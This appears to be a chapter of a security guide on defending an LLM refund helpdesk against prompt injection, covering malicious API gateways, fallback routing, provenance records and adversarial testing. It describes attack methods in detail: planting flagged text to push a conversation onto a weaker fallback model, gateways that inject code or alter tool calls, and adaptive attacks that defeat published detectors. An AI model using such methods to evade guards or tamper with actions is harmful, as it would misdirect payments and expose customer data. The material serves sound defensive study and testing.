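A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first four links and miss the fifth, so an attacker's text could lose its low label after enough rewrites. A lower threshold catches longer chains but lets low labels spread again. For refunds, passage links help a reviewer find the right sentence, but they shouldn't raise a label.

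**Endorsement.** Checks such as the payment software's comparison of accounts are the best remedy for the helpdesk, because they can verify the most important values against the shop's own records. They can't endorse a claim that no record covers, such as that the kettle arrived broken.

A person can also endorse data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent can ask a user to endorse a text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an e-mail lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. The extension also shows the agent which labels and policies apply, so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo with o4-mini, interventions across all completed tasks fell from 36.8 to 19.2, and the share of tasks completed fell only from 75.7% to 73.2%.

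Those tests assumed that people always decide correctly. An endorsement makes a mistake more serious, because someone who overlooks one hostile line in the e-mail releases all ten actions at once. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in its coding tool and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Helpdesk staff should therefore endorse only single values, such as a new account number after a phone call to the customer, and never a whole e-mail.

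### Keeping the original e-mails

A hash can confirm that a copy of an e-mail is genuine, but it can't recreate the e-mail. If the record lists the word "approved" in a summary as the guard's addition, staff need the original to check that. They also need it to restore a sentence that a filter deleted by mistake. The shop therefore has to keep originals for some time.

Archiving the originals creates a privacy risk, because it collects in one place the personal details that a guard may be there to remove. The archive also preserves every attack. If staff later ask a model to search it, that model reads the hostile e-mails, so the archive needs label 0 and the searching model shouldn't have tools.

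The shop can reduce the risk by storing originals separately from the records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a design in which each record holds a hash that points to the stored text instead of a copy. The shop can then encrypt the originals, limit access to the few people who investigate complaints, and log each time someone opens one. It can also delete an e-mail without breaking the chain of records. The field for removed passages should likewise hold sentence numbers, not the sentences themselves. The guard's summaries also contain personal details, so they belong in the protected store with the originals.

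Hashes can reveal information too. Syed and colleagues store a short hash of each text to avoid keeping sensitive content word for word. That is reasonable for a long e-mail but not for a six-digit order number, because a computer can hash all million possible numbers in about a second and find the match. For short values, the software should mix a long random secret into the hash, as *PCM* does. Once the shop deletes both the value and its secret, nobody can recover the value from the hash by guessing.

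The shop needs the original e-mail for as long as someone might dispute the refund, plus some time to investigate. UK data protection law bars a company from keeping personal data longer than it needs to, and customers can often ask for deletion. Six months would be a reasonable starting point for ordinary cases, with longer periods only for open disputes and suspected attacks. Deletion also has to cover backups and any copies that the quarantined model's provider keeps in its logs.

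## Securing routers and gateways

In this pipeline, the router is the component that decides which model answers a request. Many security papers also use the word for a gateway, a service that relays requests and replies between an application and a model provider. Anyone who writes to the helpdesk may influence its router, but only someone who runs a gateway or has broken into it can tamper with its traffic.

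### How a request influences the choice of model

A router usually chooses a model based on the request, so in the helpdesk's first version a stranger could reach the model with the refund tool just by mentioning money. An attacker may also want to reach a cheaper model that is easier to mislead or has fewer safeguards. Researchers have shown that text added to a request can make a router choose a different model.

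A builder who measures only the average attack success rate can miss this problem. Suppose an injection works on the core model once in 1,000 attempts and on a backup model once in 20, and the router sends 5% of ordinary requests to the backup. The average success rate is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

But an attacker who can steer every request to the backup succeeds 5% of the time, about fourteen times as often. The pipeline is therefore only as safe as the weakest route an attacker can reach, even if that route exists only for emergencies.

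### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's output to train another). If a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Approved customers could use the same underlying model without these classifiers, under the name Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. The safeguards on a request therefore depended on whether it was routed to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

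The fallback model receives the same request that the first model declined, as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains. No guard rewrites it in between. To get a refund of the extra processing cost, developers have to resend the system prompt, messages and tools unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, though they may change the model and settings such as the maximum length. If a classifier stops a streamed reply partway through, the API's built-in fallback also gives the second model the partial text to continue from. Fallback is on by default in Anthropic's apps, but API developers have to configure it.

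The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that content the user didn't type can therefore trigger a block. So a stranger could try to move a conversation to the weaker fallback model by planting a passage about malware in a document. In the apps, the conversation then stays on the fallback model until the user switches back. In the API, later requests in the same conversation that allow fallback may go straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

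This design makes sense for the risk it addresses, because a less capable model is less useful to someone who wants to build malware. But the switch could increase the risk of prompt injection, because an older model may be easier to mislead and it receives the same hostile text and tools. Anthropic's documents don't show whether the older model in this pair is easier to mislead, so a builder who enables fallback should test the second model as thoroughly as the first.

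### Permissions that follow the request

The safest rule is to attach permissions to the request, not the model. If the shop's software gives the core model permission to pay refunds, any request that reaches that model could trigger the refund tool. A replacement model would also get that permission without anyone deciding that it should.

The controller can create a permission for each case, such as "refund order 482913, up to its price, to the account that paid". Like Hardy's capabilities, the permission specifies both the action and its target. The payment software checks it the same way whichever model proposed the refund. Switching models may remove permissions but should never add any.

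The builder should list every route and work out how a stranger could trigger it. For the helpdesk, the list might look like this:

| Route | Trigger | How a stranger could cause it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | The request type is "question" | Write an e-mail that looks like a question | Give the model no tools |
| Core model | The request type is "refund" or "replacement" | Ask for either one | Accept proposals only for the order in that case |
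| Fallback model | A safety classifier declines the request | Include text on a flagged topic | Name a tested model, or hold the case |
| Backup provider | An outage or a rate limit | Send a flood of e-mails | Test the backup like the main model, or hold the case |
| Staff | Anything else | Write something unusual | Show staff the original e-mail |

In the redesigned helpdesk, the core model doesn't read the e-mail, so a passage about malware can't trigger its classifier. The same passage could still trigger a classifier on the quarantined model.

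Anthropic lets developers accept its recommended fallback model or name up to three themselves. The shop should name a model it has tested, because the recommended one may change. Anthropic also advises developers to set the fallback in each request, because a shared switch can get out of sync and leave some requests without a fallback. The same advice applies to permissions. A refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The provenance record should therefore include the name of the model that answered.

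### Why a gateway can read and change everything

Companies use gateways to reach several providers through one address, to keep all the bills in one place or to get lower prices. If the shop used one for its core model, a request would take this path:

1. The shop's software opens an encrypted connection to the gateway. The encryption protects the request from outsiders, but it ends at the gateway.
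2. The gateway decrypts the request, because it has to read which model the shop wants and attach a key for the provider. It now has the system prompt, the messages, the tool descriptions and any passwords in them as plain text.
3. The gateway opens another encrypted connection and sends the request to the provider. It could add instructions or name a cheaper model first.
4. The provider's reply arrives at the gateway, which decrypts it and can read any tool calls.
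5. The gateway encrypts the reply for the shop. It could change a refund from £19 to £190 before doing so.

The shop's software can confirm that the reply came from the gateway and that nobody changed it afterward, but it can't confirm that the model wrote it. The gateway hasn't broken any encryption, since the shop chose to connect to it.

A model may resist a prompt injection that a gateway adds to a request, but it can't resist a change to its reply, because it has already finished. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to replies on coding agents that were fixing bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The gateway altered a single field in the model's reply. In 69.0% of cases, the resulting code failed a hidden security check but still passed the public tests, so a developer would have seen a successful fix.

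### How often gateways tamper

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 gateways bought from online marketplaces and shops and 400 free ones collected from public communities. They planted credentials in the traffic they sent through the gateways and watched for anyone using them.

| Finding | Gateways |
|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into replies | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) |
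| Used attack triggers designed to avoid detection | 2 |
| Accessed planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency using a planted private key | 1 |

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same results, counting 9 gateways that injected malicious tool calls and 18 that abused credentials. The 18 is apparently the sum of the last two rows.

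About 2% of the gateways injected code. The sample came from marketplaces and free lists, so this figure is weak evidence about established services. It may also be too low for the sampled gateways, since one that attacks only under certain conditions might not attack during a test.

An honest operator can also expose its customers if it passes traffic to a careless or hostile service. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys to see what traffic they would receive. The decoys handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 sessions, the agent was running without asking a person to approve its actions, so a changed tool call could have taken effect immediately.

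In *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues compared 20 gateways with the official services for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They found less evidence of attacks but many other discrepancies. They confirmed no injection in 3,332 replies to ordinary questions about code and software set-up. Their requests contained no credentials and they never ran the tool calls, so the test could have missed attacks that depend on either. They also chose services that took cards or PayPal and had an English interface, so their sample was quite different from Liu and colleagues'.

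Four gateways returned a total of 30 tool calls, 24 of them from one gateway, even though the requests had forbidden tool calls. The gateways returned none when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and the official services returned none in either round. The cause could be the gateway, a service behind it or an error in translating between formats, so a shop can't rely on a "no tools" setting when its requests pass through a gateway.

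Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. In one case, the official count was 36 and two gateways reported 4,416. Customers of one of the five gateways paid for the extra tokens, according to account records. The researchers couldn't tell whether the gateways had added hidden text or only inflated the count. Hidden text would be the more serious problem for a pipeline, because the core model might be following a system prompt that the pipeline's operator has never seen.

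Some gateways may also use a different model from the one requested. Seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price differed measurably in accuracy from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. When asked for Claude Opus 5, one cheaper gateway answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official service got them all right. A different model could explain this, but so could altered instructions or settings. The difference between the price groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.07), and paying full price doesn't guarantee the same accuracy as the official service.

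A gateway could pass such a test and still send some of the shop's requests to a weaker model. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their method detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

### Attested gateways

An attested gateway handles plain text only inside a hardware enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, built one called AEGIS. It works like this:

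1. The operator publishes the source code of the relay and records a hash of the finished program in a public log.
2. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, reviews the code, builds the program and confirms that the hash matches.
3. When a session starts, the hardware signs a statement with the hash of the program that is running, a new random number and the certificate for this connection.
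4. Software on the customer's side checks the statement. It sends the request only if everything matches.
5. The enclave passes the request to a provider on a fixed list and returns the reply, without changing either.

The operator's other software still handles accounts and billing, but it never receives the text. In the researchers' tests, all four types of attack that Liu and colleagues had described worked on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. Changing the model name in the operator's records had no effect on the model named in the request.

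AEGIS adds about 6 milliseconds to a small request, while an ordinary relay would add nearly 4. It adds 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request. Reviewing the program is a greater burden than the delay, and it is necessary because the hash shows only which program is running, not whether it is safe. The part that needs review is 851 lines long, and every change to it requires a new review. In a small trial with ten planted flaws, the coding agent Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

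The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed streamed replies from that information. Attackers have broken other enclaves through hardware weaknesses. The design also assumes an honest provider. AEGIS delivers every request unchanged, even one containing a hostile e-mail, so it doesn't replace any of the helpdesk's defences against prompt injection.

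### Signatures from the provider

A provider could instead sign each tool call before sending it. Luo and colleagues propose a scheme, sign-c, that signs only the fields that determine what an agent does, such as the tool's name and arguments. The scheme first puts these fields in a standard form so that harmless reformatting by the gateway doesn't invalidate the signature. A small program on the customer's side checks the signature before the agent acts. The program also requires a signature on every reply from that route, so a gateway can't bypass the check by removing the signature.

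In the researchers' tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and it increased response time by only 0.0167%. Adoption is the obstacle because the provider has to sign the replies. Crosley, in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, notes that Liu and colleagues found no major provider offering signed replies.

The gateway can still read the text unless the customer also uses the scheme's optional encryption. If the helpdesk's quarantined model returned the order number as ordinary text, signing only tool calls would leave the number unsigned, so the signature would have to cover that text too. As with the controller's signatures on provenance records, a valid signature shows where a tool call came from but not whether running it is a good idea.

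### Checks on the customer's side

The customer can check tool calls without anyone else's help. Liu and colleagues tested three such defences: a policy that blocks any tool call it doesn't expressly allow, a screen for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can alter. The screen flagged 89.0% of plain injections but only about half of those designed to evade it, according to Crosley. A log helps with an investigation but doesn't stop the first attack.

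Coding agents are hard to protect this way because they need to run so many different commands. For example, a gateway can replace the name of a software package with a similar one, and the command will still look normal. Fu and colleagues tried 400 malicious changes on Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. Without extra protection, the agents' defence success rate was 0%. A list of permitted commands and a review by another model both helped, but neither stopped every attack.

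The helpdesk is much easier to protect, because its payment software checks the account and the amount against the shop's records. A gateway could still turn a £19 partial refund into a full one, or propose a refund for a customer who only asked a question. Asking the customer to confirm the refund on the shop's website would catch both errors, as long as the page shows the amount.

Checking replies cannot keep the request private, because the gateway has already read it. The only protection is to send less data. The redesigned helpdesk already does this for its core model, so a malicious gateway would receive only a few fields about one order.

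| Remedy | Who has to act | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the provider | Customer | Separate accounts and bills for each provider | A dishonest or compromised provider |
| Attested gateway | Gateway operator and customer | Reviewing the relay's code after each change | Message size and timing, hardware flaws, a dishonest provider |
| Provider signatures | Provider and customer | Waiting for providers to offer them | Unsigned text, and privacy unless the text is also encrypted |
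| Checks on tool calls | Customer | Writing rules for each tool | Plausible changes, and everything in the request |

### Choosing and checking a gateway

1. **Decide whether the pipeline needs a gateway.** The helpdesk uses one outside provider for its core model, so it should connect directly.
2. **Prefer an operator with something to lose.** Avoid marketplace resellers and free public lists. For a commercial service, get a contract that names every other company that will handle the traffic, because each one may be able to read it.
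3. **Treat a self-hosted gateway as critical software.** In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, that stole credentials, as Fu and colleagues report. Install only versions that someone has checked, and apply security fixes quickly.
4. **Limit what the gateway can read and spend.** Keep passwords and payment details out of prompts. Give each application its own key with a low spending limit.
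5. **Check every tool call in the shop's own software.** Reject any call that the request didn't permit, even if the gateway received a "no tools" setting.
6. **Compare the gateway with the official service.** Wu and colleagues used 25 questions per model and asked each one five times. Compare the accuracy of the answers, the input token counts and any tool calls, then compare the bill with the reported usage. Extra tokens need an explanation before the gateway handles real cases.
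7. **Plant a credential.** Put a unique, harmless login in a test request and set an alert for any attempt to use it. An alert is strong evidence of a leak, but silence proves little.
8. **Repeat the tests.** In Wu and colleagues' second round, 7 of 35 combinations of gateway and model changed from passing to failing or the reverse. Some of those changes may be noise, so repeat a failed comparison before drawing conclusions. Monthly tests are a reasonable start, using requests that resemble real traffic so that the gateway can't easily recognise them.
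9. **Decide what happens when the gateway fails.** The software should hold the case or use another route that has passed the same tests. It should never switch automatically to an untested gateway.

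## Testing the whole pipeline

A pipeline can use a sound gateway, a good guard model and a careful core model and still pay the wrong person, because a refund depends on how the parts work together. The shop should test the complete helpdesk on a copy with invented customers and a dummy bank, in this order:

1. Define the forbidden outcomes, such as a payment to an account that didn't pay for the order.
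2. Test each hop, meaning each point where one component passes something to the next.
3. Test end to end, from the incoming e-mail to the bank transfer or the reply.
4. Test with adaptive attacks, which people or software adjust to this particular defence.
5. Test ordinary work, to find out what the defences cost honest customers.
6. Repeat the tests after every model change.

### Define the forbidden outcomes

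A forbidden outcome should be an event that software can find in the payment log or the outgoing mail. The helpdesk has at least four:

- Money goes to an account other than the one that paid, and no member of staff approved it.
- A refund exceeds £200 or the price of the order.
- The shop refunds an order although its customer didn't ask for a refund.
- A reply gives one customer's details to somebody else.

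"The model obeyed an injected instruction" is a poor choice for this list because testers would have to interpret the model's text to detect it, and obeying does no harm if the payment software refuses the call.

Many studies have another model decide whether an attack succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that such graders are unreliable because hostile text can mislead them too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. Results also depend on the grader's instructions. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, had two models grade the same outputs from GPT-5 and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.90 when the instructions precisely defined an unsafe output and 0.06 when they vaguely asked for a safety rating. Testers don't need a grader when they can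 confirm an attack's success directly, for example by finding a transfer in the dummy bank's log.

### Test each hop

For each hop, testers should give the receiving component the worst output the sending component could produce. They don't need to find an attack that causes it. They can send the payment software a call for £190 to a stranger's account, or give the controller a sentence where it expects an order number. They can also put an instruction in a delivery note and check whether it reaches the core model. Ordinary software should refuse all of these every time, so a single failure is a bug to fix.

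Models fail some of the time, so testers have to measure rates. Testers usually measure a guard by its detection rate, the share of attacks it flags. This rate doesn't measure the pipeline's safety, partly because it depends on which attacks are in the test. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tested five published attacks on an agent that had Meta's Prompt Guard in front of a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Two never succeeded, while another succeeded 31.2% of the time.

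A detection rate also leaves out everything that happens away from the guard. It doesn't count delivery notes that the guard never reads, or approvals that the guard invents in its own summary. But a missed attack may do no harm, because a later component may stop it. For an attack that has to pass through the guard, the core model and the payment software,

P(wrong payment) = P(guard misses) × P(core model acts, given the miss) × P(payment software accepts, given the act)

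If the payment software never accepts a wrong account, the last factor is zero, and no attack on the models can send money to one. If it accepts any account and the core model follows every instruction, safety depends entirely on the guard.

The words "given the miss" are easy to overlook when a pipeline has two guards. Suppose each guard misses 10% of attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, but this is correct only if the misses are independent, so that an attack that gets past one guard is no more likely than any other attack to get past the other. In general,

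P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

If the first guard misses 10% of attacks and the second misses 60% of those, 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of attacks get past both. If the two guards miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and the second guard blocks no additional attacks.

Two guards trained on similar examples probably have similar weaknesses. To measure the overlap, testers should run the second guard only on the attacks that the first guard missed. If the first guard misses about 10% of attacks, a test with 1,000 attacks would give about 100 useful cases. The result would apply only to fixed attacks, because an adaptive attacker keeps revising a message until it gets past both guards. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

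### Test the pipeline end to end

In an end-to-end test, testers should send attacks through every route a stranger could use: the body of an e-mail, a forwarded thread, an attachment and a delivery note. They then look for forbidden outcomes and record which component stopped each attack.

ChannelGuard shows what such a record can reveal. It protects a pipeline in which one model plans, three do the work and one writes the answer. Software checks the text at six handoffs, which the researchers call gates. Each gate compares every sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks text that is too close in meaning. The researchers ran an ablation, removing one part at a time to see what each contributes. The table shows attack success rates for injections in the user's own message.

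| Attack and gates in use | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no gates | 80% | 77% |
| Standard attack, all six gates | 3% | 10% |
| Standard attack, first gate removed | 73% | 77% |
| Standard attack, any one other gate removed | 3% | 10% |
| Reworded attack, no gates | 63% | 57% |
| Reworded attack, all six gates | 60% | 57% |

In the ablation, the first gate provided almost all the protection, but rewording the attack made it nearly useless. The other five gates may still be worth having, because the ablation used only attacks that entered through the user's message, where the first gate sits. In a separate test with five models, the gate on tool results blocked all 30 attacks hidden in those results for every model. Builders should therefore repeat the ablation for every route into the pipeline.

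Each condition in the table had only 30 trials, so the margin of error is up to 18 percentage points either way. With GPT-5 and all six gates, 5 of 30 attacks succeeded in one experiment and 2 of 30 in another. The fall from 80% to 3% is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between 3% and 10%.

A result of zero successful attacks needs the same caution. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. No successes in 30 trials is therefore consistent with a rate of 10%, while no successes in 300 puts the rate below about 1% for attacks of the kind tested.

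The record of what stopped each attack also shows which protection the developer controls. Without any gates, GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud withstood all 90 attacks hidden in tool results and stored notes. Azure's filter stopped 54, and the models handled the other 36 safely. Hossain and colleagues call this "borrowed safety" because it may disappear when the developer changes the model or the provider.

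### Check the test itself

Public benchmarks are an easy source of attacks, but their scores can be misleading. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined three of them and found faults in each.

Agent Security Bench counted an attack as successful if the agent called a tool that the attacker controlled. But the benchmark added that tool to the agent's selection for each part of a task, even when the agent hadn't chosen it. When an undefended GPT-4o agent was allowed to choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from over 70% to 9.25%, so most of the apparent weakness had come from the benchmark. The benchmark also measured useful work badly, because it gave full marks to models that called every available tool.

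In AgentDojo, some injections replaced information that the agent needed, such as the items and amounts on a bill, which made the task impossible. The scoring could also fail an agent for sending an extra message along with the right one. Correcting these faults raised the share of tasks that undefended GPT-4o completed under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Published figures for task completion under attack on the original version are therefore probably too low.

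InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work at all, so a defence that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The shop can avoid these faults in its own tests. Testers should add an attack to an e-mail without deleting the customer's request, then run the same e-mail without the attack to confirm that the pipeline can handle the request. They should also report a result for every type of attack and every defence setting. Paul and Nandy's figures for signed messages were hard to interpret because they lacked this breakdown.

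### Test with attacks adapted to the defence

A fixed set of attacks tests a defence only against messages whose writers didn't know about that defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table lists several of the prompt injection defences they tested.

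| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks or repeats text in the prompt to keep the model on the user's task | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the core model to ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect injections before the core model reads them | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections before the core model reads them | 71% |
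| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% against the two prompting defences. The researchers used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table isn't a ranking.

Unlike a stranger writing to a helpdesk, the attackers had plenty of computing power, and the software that attacked the detectors could see each detector's confidence score. The shop should never reveal a guard's score or verdict in a reply, so that real attackers can't use it. But people succeeded with much less information. In a competition, more than 500 participants collectively beat every defence on a selected set of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The shop therefore needs human testers as well as software.

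In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write attacks using only the protected system's replies as feedback. They tested it against seven defences for Qwen3-4B and averaged the results over 13 benchmarks. The table compares the trained model with a fixed attack that combines several standard tricks.

| Defence | Benign utility | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, one try | Adaptive attack, any of ten tries |
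|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| Prompt Guard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

PIGuard prevents about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when tested with the fixed attack, but only about a tenth when the attacker gets a single adaptive try. The Sanitizer also did worse under adaptive attacks, with attack success rising from zero to 30%. DataFilter and DataSentinel resisted attacks best but lost the most ordinary work, and no defence did well at both resisting attacks and preserving ordinary work.

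Most attacks on undefended Qwen3-4B succeeded, so these rates would probably be lower with a stronger core model. A low rate can also mean that the attacker was poorly prepared. On AgentDojo, PISmith's attacks on GPT-5 nano succeeded 24% of the time on one try, and 52% after the attacking model was trained on a wider range of tasks.

Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. But a builder should assume that a determined attacker will get past any guard, and should design the payment checks to work when that happens.

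A stranger can also keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, then

P(at least one success in *n* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if an attack works only 2% of the time, an attacker who can send 50 e-mails will probably succeed, because the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Real tries usually aren't independent. With DataFilter, a success rate of 49% on one try would give 99.9% over ten independent tries, but Yin and colleagues measured 71%, evidently because some cases blocked almost every attempt while others were easy to attack. An attacker who learns from each failure can also do better than the formula predicts. Testers should therefore measure success over whole series of e-mails as well as single ones. The shop should also limit the number of automatic attempts per order, because an attacker can easily avoid a limit per sender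 by using fake addresses.

The testers need the prompts, the source code and a description of every check. They also need to see the result of each attempt and be able to try again. If they still can't cause a forbidden outcome, the shop has good evidence that the pipeline prevents it, but not proof, since someone with more time or a new idea might succeed.

### Test ordinary work

With GPT-5, one filter in the ChannelGuard study stopped every attack but also blocked all 30 ordinary questions.

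The shop can measure benign utility by running several hundred old e-mails through the pipeline and comparing the results with what staff decided at the time. It should count how many cases the pipeline handled correctly, how many it sent to staff and how many it got wrong. The set should include awkward but honest messages, such as one from a customer who wants a replacement instead of a refund, or from one who really has closed the card used for the order.

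Testers should also measure how much legitimate work the pipeline completes during an attack, because a detector can discard useful information along with the injection. Prompt Guard did this with one of the attacks it stopped completely, and He and colleagues found that the agent finished only 17.9% of its users' tasks, compared with 46.0% when it had no defence.

False alarms are a problem too, and they can greatly outnumber correct alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. If its guard detects 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary messages, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

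| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Ordinary messages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All messages | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The share of alarms that are real is

95 / 1,094 ≈ 9%

On a benchmark with equal numbers of attacks and ordinary messages, 99% of the same guard's alarms would be real. A vendor could quote that figure honestly, but the shop couldn't use it to estimate the share of real alarms in its own workload.

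At two minutes per message, staff would need about 36 hours to read the flagged messages, and about one in twelve would be an attack. For half the alarms to be real, the guard's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Before choosing a threshold, the shop should measure the false-alarm rate on its own mail and work out how many alarms its staff can handle.

### Repeat the tests after every change

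The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes a model, a prompt, a provider, a tool or a field that the core model receives. Testing only one type of attack could hide a loss of protection. Attacks in the user's message succeeded 33% of the time with GPT-5 behind Azure's filter, compared with 80% for Qwen3-4B, which had no provider filter. But attacks hidden in tool results rarely succeeded with either model, so a team that switched from GPT-5 to Qwen3-4B and retested only those attacks would see little difference.

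Providers can also update a model without changing its name. The shop should use fixed model versions where it can and run a small set of tests every week even if it has changed nothing itself.

Once testers have found successful attacks, an organisation may want to train its guard on them. A larger collection of attacks doesn't necessarily produce a better defence, according to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a November article on the news site Help Net Security. The article covers the PIPETTE study, in which He and colleagues had automated attackers practise on Qwen3-4B in 560 tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's successful attacks, then tested each copy on 40 other tasks with three attacks that weren't in its training data. The last column shows the result for the most successful of the three.

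| Attacker | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 8 of 40 (20.0%) |

The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers attribute this to both attackers' tendency to reuse a few techniques in new wording, so the model learned to resist only a few kinds of attack from thousands of examples. They designed PIPETTE's attacker to look for new techniques. It collected the most attacks, and the model trained on them was the most resistant, so the problem was probably the lack of variety rather than the number of attacks.

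PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of four comparisons across two models and two training methods. But apart from the 19 against 11 in the table, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The study therefore doesn't suggest that training made the model easier to hijack than it was without training. The researchers don't claim that repetition was the only cause.

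The shop should count the techniques in its collection as well as the messages. It should also keep some techniques out of the training data to test whether the guard resists unfamiliar attacks.

### Acceptance checklist for the helpdesk

The checklist applies to the redesigned helpdesk. Staff should approve each refund until every item passes. For a check in ordinary software, one failure fails the item. The sample sizes for models are reasonable minimums, based on the 3/*n* rule.

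| Item | Evidence that passes | Evidence that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refund account | The payment software refuses every test call that names an account other than the one that paid, unless staff have approved it | One unapproved transfer to another account |
| Amount and order | It refuses every call above £200 or the amount still refundable, and every call for an order outside the case | One such payment |
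| Unwanted refunds | None of 300 varied e-mails that don't ask for a refund leads to one | One such refund, unless the customer has to confirm it on the shop's website |
| Input to the core model | Logs from all tests contain only the permitted fields, with every value in range | Any free text from an e-mail or a delivery note |
| Customer details | Invented details planted in the order database never reach the wrong address | One planted detail in a reply to somebody else |
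| Provenance records | The payment software refuses calls whose record is missing, altered or reused, and a reviewer can trace every test refund to its e-mail | One accepted call with a bad record, or a refund that nobody can trace |
| Component failures | When testers crash, delay or overload each component, the software holds the case for a person | The original e-mail reaches the core model, or a refund goes out unchecked |
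| Other routes | Every fallback model and backup provider passes the same tests as the main route | A live route without test results |
| Adaptive attacks | At least two outside testers with full knowledge of the design cause no forbidden outcome in two weeks and at least 500 attempts | One forbidden outcome, even if it took hundreds of attempts |
| Ordinary work | On 300 old e-mails, the pipeline makes no wrong payment and sends staff no more cases than they can handle | A wrong payment, or a queue that staff can't clear each day |
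| Staff approval | Staff reject or check by phone all 20 false account changes that testers mix into their normal work | Staff approve one without checking |
| Changes | The versions of every model and prompt in use match those in the latest complete test | Any version in use that the shop hasn't tested |
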